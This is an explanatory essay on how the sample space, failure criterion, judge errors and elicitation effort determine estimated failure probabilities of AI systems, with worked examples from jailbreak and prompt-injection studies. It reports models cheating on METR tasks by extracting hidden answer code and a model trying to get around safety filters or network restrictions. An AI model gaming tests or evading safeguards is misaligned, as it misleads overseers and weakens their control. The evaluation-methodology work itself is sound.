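# Defining the Sample Space for Estimating a Deployed AI System's Failure Probability

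## What a failure probability refers to

The failure probability of an AI system is the chance that one use of it ends in an outcome that somebody has decided to count as a failure, such as a chatbot giving a recipe for a poison or a medical summary stating the wrong dose. Developers estimate this probability before they release a model, and regulators, auditors and customers have to decide how much to trust the estimate. Such estimates predate chatbots. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its software-based protection system originally had to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs the system to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure, and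 the regulators eventually accepted a claim of once in 1,000.

"This model fails once in 10,000 uses" has the same form, but it leaves unspecified which uses are meant, which version of the software is used, and what the model fails at. The number has a meaning only relative to a process that somebody could repeat, and two honest testers who repeat different processes will report different numbers for the same model.

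### Trials, outcomes and events

A trial is one run of a repeatable process, such as one roll of a die. The sample space is the set of possible outcomes of the trial, here the six faces. An event is any subset of the sample space, and it happens when the outcome of the trial is in that subset. For example, "an even number" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. A probability measure assigns every event a number between 0 and 1. The whole sample space gets 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. With a fair die each face gets 1/6, so "an even number" gets 3/6. A loaded die has the same sample space but a different measure, so the rates depend on the process that produces the outcomes and cannot be worked out from a list of possible outcomes alone.

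In a chatbot trial, a prompt might arrive, the model generate one response, and a judge (the person, rule or second model that decides in practice) mark the response as a failure or not. The outcome is the prompt together with the response, and the sample space is the set of all such pairs. The failure event is the set of pairs that count as failures under a written criterion. The probability of a pair is the probability that the prompt arrives times the probability that the model then gives that response. There are far too many possible prompts to write out this probability distribution in full, but anyone with access to the system and its traffic can sample from it, which is enough for estimation.

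The judge's step is easy to forget. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* illustrates its effect with a blind reporter who draws balls from an urn of only white balls and calls out "white" or "black" at random. In the long run, half of the reports are "black". In the same way, a judge that guessed between success and failure at random would give any chatbot a failure rate of 50%.

### Probability as a long-run rate

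On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it happens as the number of trials with the same set-up grows without limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a machine-learnt model's failure probability this way, as the limiting relative frequency of incorrect responses over an infinite sequence of random inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that because software fails during execution, a probability of failure is a claim about repeated executions. Most software assurance examines specifications, code and other documents, and this cannot directly demonstrate a failure rate. Philosophical critics' objections to the frequency reading are strongest for systems that run only once, but the reading fits a chatbot that answers millions of prompts well enough.

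Describing a repeatable process doesn't settle which class of cases to use, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose someone wants the chance that a particular aircraft will crash. They could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of that make, or of the aircraft that the same airline flew in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all of these classes, their rates differ, and arithmetic alone can't determine which to use. Similarly, a chatbot conversation may be with a particular model, in Portuguese and about medication, and each of these classes may have a different failure rate. Describing the process at least shows others which class was chosen, so they can dispute it.

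### Where the randomness comes from

Even when a program itself has no randomness, its failures can be random because the arrival of inputs is. Bishop and colleagues recall that some decades ago software experts called a "reliability" expressed as a probability meaningless, because software fails systematically. The reply, now widely accepted, grants that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever those circumstances recur exactly, but holds that it is uncertain which circumstances cause failure and when they will occur in use. For an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, the arrival of inputs is the only source of randomness, and the failure probability is the combined frequency of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

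Language models add randomness by sampling their outputs. A model writes text in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random, using probabilities computed from the preceding text. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely piece. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled responses to the same prompts and found that many prompts had a small but non-zero chance of producing the behaviour under test, often below 1%. This was true even of prompts that the model refused nearly every time.

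Training also introduces randomness, since it typically starts from random numbers and takes its examples in random order, so following the same recipe twice yields two different models. Software reliability theory had a version of this idea long before language models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a development project as one random draw from all the programs that people could have written to the same requirements, with the development method determining each program's probability. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) sampled models in this way in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained small existing models further on ordinary question-and-answer data, five times each, changing only the random seed, and then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of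 the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, attribute about half of the variance in overall non-refusal rates among 150 small models to the training data, and the rest to randomness in the training runs.

Whether a trial includes the making of the system depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For a company deploying one finished model, training is already done, so its result is part of the configuration. The configuration is everything fixed about the system under test, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), standing instructions, sampling settings, tools and safeguards. A regulator who wants to know how safe models from a given training recipe tend to be has to let the training vary and count each model as one sample, no matter how many responses it has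 produced.

### Per-prompt and average failure probability

Fix the configuration and the judge, and take one prompt x. The per-prompt failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) models each response as the toss of a biased coin, with a separate bias for every prompt; Jones and colleagues call the same quantity the elicitation probability. The average failure probability weights each prompt by how often it arrives:

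p = E over x of p(x) = Σ P(x) · p(x)

Here E stands for the average over randomly arriving prompts, and P(x) is the input distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes an average of this kind from 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts. It averages the failure rates on the 90 prompts and multiplies the result by an expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents. Because every prompt has equal weight, the projection is right only if the 90 prompts represent equal shares of the deployment's traffic. Otherwise it is off by an unknown amount.

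Now imagine a chatbot that receives 1,000 kinds of prompt, all equally common. On 999 kinds it never fails. On the remaining kind it fails half the time. Its average failure probability is (999 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. That is the answer for one random prompt, and other trials have other answers:

| What counts as one trial | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One response to a fixed prompt of a safe kind | 0 |
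| One response to a fixed prompt of the bad kind | 50% |
| One response to a random prompt | 0.05% |
| A session of 20 random prompts | about 1% |
| 20 responses to the same random prompt | about 0.1% |

All five are correct.

The figure for the session of 20 random prompts comes from a formula that turns up everywhere in this field. If one trial fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If n trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. At least one failure is the only alternative, so its probability is

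1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0005 and n = 20, this gives 0.00995. When n × p is small, the formula stays close to n × p, the expected number of failures, which here is 0.01. The gap widens as n grows. Over 2,000 random prompts, the expected number of failures is 1, while the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The 20 responses in the last row of the table are not independent, because they share a prompt. In 999 sessions out of 1,000, that prompt is harmless and no response fails. In the remaining session, about ten responses fail. The expected number of failures per session is still 0.01, but far fewer sessions have any failures than if the responses were independent. For a known list of prompts, Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…, and when each prompt is drawn independently, the average of that expression is again 1 − (1 −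 p)^n.

The randomness in the example comes from both the prompts and the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into a part that comes from questions differing in difficulty and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. For one random prompt to the imaginary chatbot, the two parts are almost equal, with 0.00024975 from the prompts and 0.00025 from the answers. Wang warns that repeating a test on the same questions, however many times, reveals only the variation in answers, not how much the score would change with a different, equally well-chosen set of questions.

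### Estimand and estimate

The five numbers in the table are estimands, which are quantities that somebody might want to know. A tester can't observe an estimand, only estimate it from a finite set of trials. Suppose the tester sends the imaginary chatbot 1,000 random prompts and collects one response to each. The estimand is 0.05%, but about 61% of such tests will contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. A test with one failure gives an estimate of 0.1%, twice the true value. Estimates for a single prompt can be wrong in the same way, since a prompt with a failure probability of 1% will show no failures in ten responses about nine times out of ten.

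Bishop and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Because the world is variable, it is uncertain whether the system will fail on the next demand. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, and the failure probability describes it. The assessor is also uncertain about the value of that probability because their knowledge is limited, and this is epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

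More data also cannot fix a comparison between two different estimands. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On the same model, one method had an attack success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31. But the lower rate was based on one response per harmful request, while the higher was based on 392 (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), with a request counted as a success if the highest-scoring response passed the judge. By the formula above, a request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Both figures are called "attack success rate", but the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

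When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the sampling experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Both can happen because the average of p(x) can stay the same while the values for individual requests change. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The average is 0.2, and 49 tries at each request will succeed on only 20 of them. If every request instead succeeds with probability 0.2, the average is the same, but 49 tries at each will succeed on practically all 100. The experiment showed a milder shift in the same direction, with many requests becoming less likely to succeed and others rising slightly from almost zero. Estimating what a persistent attacker can do with one request therefore requires the spread of p(x) as well as its average.

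### The choices that fix the process

Before a failure probability has a definite value, somebody has to settle the following.

- The failure event. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* the open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of responses at temperature 0 and the open model Gemma in essentially none, while Gemma had by far the higher rate of non-refusal, 14.14%. Which of the two fails more often depends on what counts.
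- The unit of trial: one response, one session, one completed task, one user's month.
- The configuration, including any filters and other software around the model.
- The elicitation, meaning the effort that goes into drawing the behaviour out, whether by clever prompting, tools, further training or 392 attempts in place of one.
- The inputs and the probability with which each of them arrives.
- The test conditions, and in particular whether the system behaves under test as it does in use.

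## Choosing the failure event and the unit of trial

Suppose an AI agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database contains no reservation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this case to distinguish the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A tester who reads only the agent's final message would pass this run, even though checking the database would show that it failed. A failure criterion therefore has to specify what evidence the tester checks as well as what counts as failure.

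### Writing the criterion

Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts, working separately, would agree on whether a run passed. But experts often disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 model responses to people with serious mental health problems, and they agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. A criterion for such cases also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose three clinicians rate 100 responses, all three object to 10 of them, and exactly one objects to another 20. The failure rate is 10% if a failure requires a majority, but 30% if one objection is enough.

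Agreement on which responses count as failures is not sufficient either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply this definition and get the same answer, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Most jailbreak studies use a more plausible criterion and count a failure when the model complies with a harmful request. This criterion depends heavily on the list of requests, because complying is a failure only if the request really was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "political activities" requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks against the OpenAI policy that the requests were supposed to violate. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with seven might, and complying with the other two would not. Several are questions about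 whether the model *can* do something, so a model could truthfully answer yes without doing anything forbidden. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refused the one clear violation and complied with several borderline requests. It therefore failed several times in this category if compliance counts as failure, but never if only a clear policy violation counts. The published comparison had reported attack success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

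Testers' mistakes can also create failures. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the checking program looked in only one place. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" to book a flight as the task required because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic recommends keeping a known correct solution for every task, and suspecting the task rather than the agent if 100 attempts all fail. However, testers who re-examine only the surprising failures will lower the estimated failure probability, because they will remove wrongly failed runs but keep wrongly passed ones. If they change the criterion, they should rescore every run.

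Many tasks have several success conditions. In Anthropic's example of a refund agent, the evaluation checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the refund went through, and whether the tone was appropriate. If 2% of runs skip the identity check and 10% have a bad tone, then between 10% and 12% fail on at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. Most of these runs fail only on tone. Someone worried about fraud needs the 2% figure, so it is better to report a separate rate for each kind of failure than to merge failures of very different severity.

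### What counts as one trial

OpenAI reported how often ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, counting both the users active in a week and the messages:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates describe user behavior, not model failures, but the same issue arises for both. A user who sends many messages has many chances to send one that counts, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. In the suicide row, the event changes along with the unit. OpenAI's figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide. The ratio of the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how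 such messages are spread among users.

A failure rate measured per small unit gives only a range for the rate per larger unit. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a developer's report on the model's testing, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a run, meaning its work on one task. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.01% and every run has 200 completions. If no run contains more than one bad completion, 2% of runs are affected. If the bad completions fill whole runs, only 0.01% of runs are affected. A company with 1,000 runs a day could therefore have anywhere from one affected run every ten days to 20 a day. Some clustering seems likely, because an agent that meets a barrier may try several ways around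 it, but only counting by run would show how much.

Larger units can also change which events count as failures. An agent that enters a wrong command, reads the error message and corrects itself has failed at a step but may still complete the task. Anthropic points out that an agent's mistakes can also propagate and compound over many steps. For both reasons, testers have to score whole runs to estimate how often runs fail.

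Users may care about more than one run. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, so a customer who uses it three times has about a 58% chance of meeting at least one failure. For a programmer who can keep one good attempt and discard the rest, the same agent fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens less than 2% of the time.

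The best unit of trial is usually the one that contains the whole harm. A single response can contain a complete recipe for a poison, so it makes sense to count responses for that failure. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over months without any single response that a judge would fail. A test that scores responses separately would miss it, so the unit has to be a user followed over time.

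### One attempt or the best of many

The term "attack success rate" often obscures the unit of trial in jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the share of an attacker's goals that are met, although it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is a harmful request, such as help with building a phishing website, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal.

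Chouldechova and colleagues treat each published rate as an estimate of what they call the attack success probability. A threat model and a rule for combining attempts into one verdict per goal define this probability. The threat model has three components: success criteria, which specify the responses that count as undesirable; a distribution of goals, which specifies what attackers want and how often; and conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The test uses a judge as a proxy for the success criteria and a finite list of requests as a proxy for the distribution of goals.

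Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would estimate both numbers more precisely, but the comparison would still be useless.

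The rates of 0.89 and 0.31 from the previous section have this problem, because the first test allowed 392 responses per request and the second allowed only one. The method with the lower rate had worked through 500 versions of each request, but the test used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would try 392 of those versions and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

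They also tested how often repeating a request succeeds without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from the published comparison of jailbreaks and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, with the randomness of its outputs set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the published comparison had a success rate of 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But a 60% success rate in 50 attempts doesn't show that a new jailbreak works better than making the plain request 50 times.

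How fast the rate rises with the number of attempts depends on how much the targets differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. The last column below shows what the previous section's formula would predict if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

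| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The prediction from the one-attempt rate is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others and most of the later attempts go to cases with a tiny chance of success. Attackers adapting after each failure can't explain the gap, because adaptation would raise the measured rates. Reporting only the one-attempt rate would still have hidden most of the risk at 100 attempts.

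Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts is sometimes harmless. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for a later prompt injection test, in which the attack success rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra attempts cannot lower an attacker's success rate, so the one-attempt rate against Opus 5 must be 2.0% or less, and Opus 5 resisted these attacks better whether the models are compared at one attempt or at 15. In the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, however, the extra attempts favoured the method that came out ahead.

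Studies don't use the labels for these counting rules consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If each of two attacks always succeeds on a different half of the goals and fails on the rest, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

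### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the judge has applied the criterion perfectly. In practice the judge is often another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read millions of responses, and it makes two kinds of error. Let α be the true failure rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. A fraction α of responses are real failures, and the judge marks TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are acceptable, and it marks FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives

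expected reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores from equally accurate judging. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Working backwards from those numbers gives the judge's error rates:

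| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so readers can't tell from "our judge is 80% accurate" whether a reported rate is too high or too low.

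Judges do differ in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Changing the judge reversed the order of the two models. In the same study, the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

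With known error rates, a tester can solve the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the estimator requires TPR to be greater than FPR. If a judge guesses at random, the two are equal, so the formula divides by zero and the judge's reports contain no information about α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the difference between TPR and FPR is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator.

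The judge's error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Without correction, this judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 25% and understates it when the true rate is higher. In one of the paper's cases, an interval narrower than ten percentage points for the corrected rate required about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of test responses.

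Ten points may be good enough for comparing models on a hard exam, but not for measuring failures that happen once in 10,000 responses. Suppose an excellent judge catches 99% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. A million responses contain 100 failures, and the judge flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable responses. The reported rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in 100 is a real failure. If the developer eliminated every failure, the reported rate would fall only to 1.00%. OpenAI compares its searches for rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

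The formula gives the right answer here if the tester knows the FPR exactly. But suppose the tester estimates it from 1,000 acceptable responses. The judge should flag about ten of them, though it could easily flag seven or 13 by chance. If it flags seven, the estimated FPR is 0.7% and the corrected failure rate is about 0.32%, more than 30 times too high. If it flags 13, the corrected rate is about −0.30%, which is impossible. The estimates are this far off because a difference of three flags changes the estimated FPR by 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate the tester wants to measure.

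When failures are this rare, uncertainty about the FPR matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR, because the FPR applies to nearly every response. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the mix of calibration examples after a small pilot, and in this case most of the human labels should go to acceptable responses. People could also reread everything the judge flags. This would remove the false alarms and require about 10,000 readings per million responses, but it would not find the failures that the judge missed.

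Missed failures can be the larger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds that a judge used on agents handling transactions with real customers caught only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. If such a judge reports a failure rate of 10%, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed rate of false alarms. The paper presents this range as an illustration, because the one-fifth figure is based on patterns of failure, while the formula needs the share of failed turns in a conversation. It concludes more firmly that, without human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, since a judge that catches nothing would also report 0%.

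A judge calibrated on one model may not be calibrated for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on each. The Claude 2.1 case is a counterexample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and, where it matters, for each jailbreak, because a jailbreak may produce strange text that the judge wrongly classifies as a success.

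False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, and its errors are independent, then a model that refuses all 392 attempts at a request still has a 98% chance of having at least one refusal counted as a success. Errors on similar refusals are probably not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. But a judge that is good enough for one attempt per request may still be useless for 392, so evaluators have to check its error rates under the counting rule that the test will use.

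### When the system breaks the rules of the test

A criterion also has to cover runs in which the system gets the right result by forbidden means. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. The time horizon measures capability rather than failure probability, but estimating it still requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded.

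METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had previously tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
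|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

These are three different estimands: success by permitted means, success among attempts without detected cheating, and success by any means. Discarding the attempts with detected cheating removes outcomes from the sample space. If a model cheats mostly when it can't solve a task honestly, the remaining attempts make it look more capable than it is. Here, discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate of 71 hours had an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

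The same choice arises in estimating a failure probability. If an agent passes its tests by copying the hidden answers, a buyer who wants working software should count the run as a failure. Someone studying whether agents respect restrictions should count the cheating itself as the failure event, even in runs where it produced nothing useful. Both need a way to detect cheating, because otherwise they will count it as honest success.

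How an evaluator scores answers reached in unintended ways sometimes hardly matters. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved check flagged more such answers. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three of them as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a group of agents, it reran 11 questions with the leaked answers blocked. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Unlike discarding an attempt or marking it wrong, rerunning the question gives the system a chance to succeed without the leaked answer.

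## Fixing the system configuration and the elicitation effort

When Anthropic reran 11 BrowseComp questions with the leaked answers blocked, it changed what the agents' search tool could return, so the reruns were trials of a slightly different process. Two runs are trials of the same process only if the tester holds the whole configuration fixed, and the model's name specifies only a small part of it. A tester has to record at least the following.

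- The model version. Different weights can share one name. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, mention that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests hacking ability.
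- The system prompt, word for word. These are the standing instructions that precede every conversation.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature.
- The reasoning budget, meaning how much text a model may write for itself before it answers. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per call to the model. A separate limit, 5 to 30 million tokens in their main experiment, applied to a whole attempt at a task.
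- The tools and surrounding software. McFadyen and colleagues' software replaced earlier parts of a long attempt with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens, and it ended an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Rules like these can decide whether an attempt succeeds. AISI also warns, in a post on reading transcripts, that agent tests depend on many pieces of software and so have many places for bugs.
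- The safeguards. OpenAI describes three layers against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen traffic, and detection that works offline, outside the conversation. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. The same prompt can therefore have different failure probabilities for different users.

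### What an update does to old evidence

An update to any of these items ends the earlier series of trials, even if the product keeps its name. In guidance from 2024, AISI listed changes after release that call for new tests, including significant model updates, new tools such as web search, further training for a specific field, and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The list also includes events outside the developer's control, such as new agent software or a newly discovered way around safeguards, which change what people can get out of the system without changing the system itself.

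Old evidence can still be worth something. Let b be the share of uses that went well before the update and fail after it, and let f be the share that failed before and go well now. Then

new failure probability = old failure probability + b − f

If testers had established a rate of 1 in 10,000 before the update and know only that b is at most 1%, the new rate could be as high as 1.01%, about 100 times the old one. To keep using the old figure, the developer would have to show that b is itself around 1 in 10,000 or less, which takes about as much testing as starting again. Sometimes the design of the change reduces the testing needed. If a new tool is available in only one product and nothing else has changed, the evidence for the other products still holds.

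An unchanged average score doesn't show that b is small, because b and f can cancel out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models beat older ones on average but do worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Those comparisons are between successive models, and a minor update presumably breaks fewer tasks.

For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The reruns show whether known faults have stayed fixed, which is mostly information about f. Only the new rounds could reveal what the update had broken.

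### Sampling the same prompts repeatedly

In two 2026 papers, Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, measured how often fixed prompts lead to failures under a fixed configuration. Both papers use prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of requests sorted by type of risk, and test the same four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

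*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, to produce 9,000 responses per model at temperature 0. The incident projection described earlier is based on those responses. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used about 225 prompts with 100 responses each, or about 22,500 responses per model. Both papers report the same calibration run on Gemma, so they are closer to one study than to two independent ones.

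In the calibration run, Gemma's failure rate rose with temperature, from 5.5% at 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main comparison in the 90-prompt paper used the same prompts and equal numbers of responses at each temperature. Between 0 and 0.8, failure rates barely changed for three models, including Gemma, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to about 3%. The 225-prompt paper reports that failures became more common at higher temperatures in its main comparison too. The 90-prompt result is the better guide because it has matched response counts and confidence intervals for each model.

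Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next token, which can make it repeat itself. A little randomness may have prevented this, which could explain why the model failed less often at higher temperatures. If so, raising the temperature reduced one kind of failure and would not necessarily reduce harmful answers.

The 225-prompt paper also states that estimated failure probabilities increase with the number of responses per prompt. This mixes up two estimands. The average failure rate has the same expected value whether a tester collects one response per prompt or 100, but the share of prompts that have failed at least once increases. In the paper's own test with three responses per prompt, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures, so 18.3% failed at least once, while the average failure rate was 14.4%.

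In the 90-prompt paper, Gemma scored 0.978 with three responses per prompt, on a scale that gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for a non-refusal and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. The labels from 100 responses per prompt imply a score of 0.876. Both tests used the same prompts at temperature 0, and the gap is much too large to be chance, so something besides the number of responses probably differed between them. Readers can't tell what it was, so they can't accept the paper's explanation that shallow testing caused the gap.

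Small open models are good for this kind of work because their weights stay fixed, so anyone can rerun the same configuration, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. They are also cheap to test. The 90-prompt paper puts the cost of 50 judged responses to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model. Experiments on such models can show that a phenomenon exists, such as intermittent failures on a fixed prompt even at temperature 0. They can also expose mistakes in a method before anyone spends money on larger models.

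Small models can't supply failure rates for frontier systems, the most capable of the day. Temperature did not have the same effect even across Broadwater's four models, and none of them ran with the long reasoning, tools and classifiers of a current commercial agent. A small model may also have a failure rate of zero only because it lacks the ability to do the harmful thing, so if a 7-billion-parameter model never breaks into a network, that is no evidence that a stronger model would refrain.

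### Elicitation as a choice of sample space

"Can this model do it?" and "does this model tend to do it?" are questions about different sample spaces. Let S be a set of set-ups, each consisting of a prompt and a configuration, and let p(s) be the probability that a run with set-up s produces the behaviour in question. Then

capability within S = the largest p(s) for any s in S

tendency in use = Σ P(s) · p(s)

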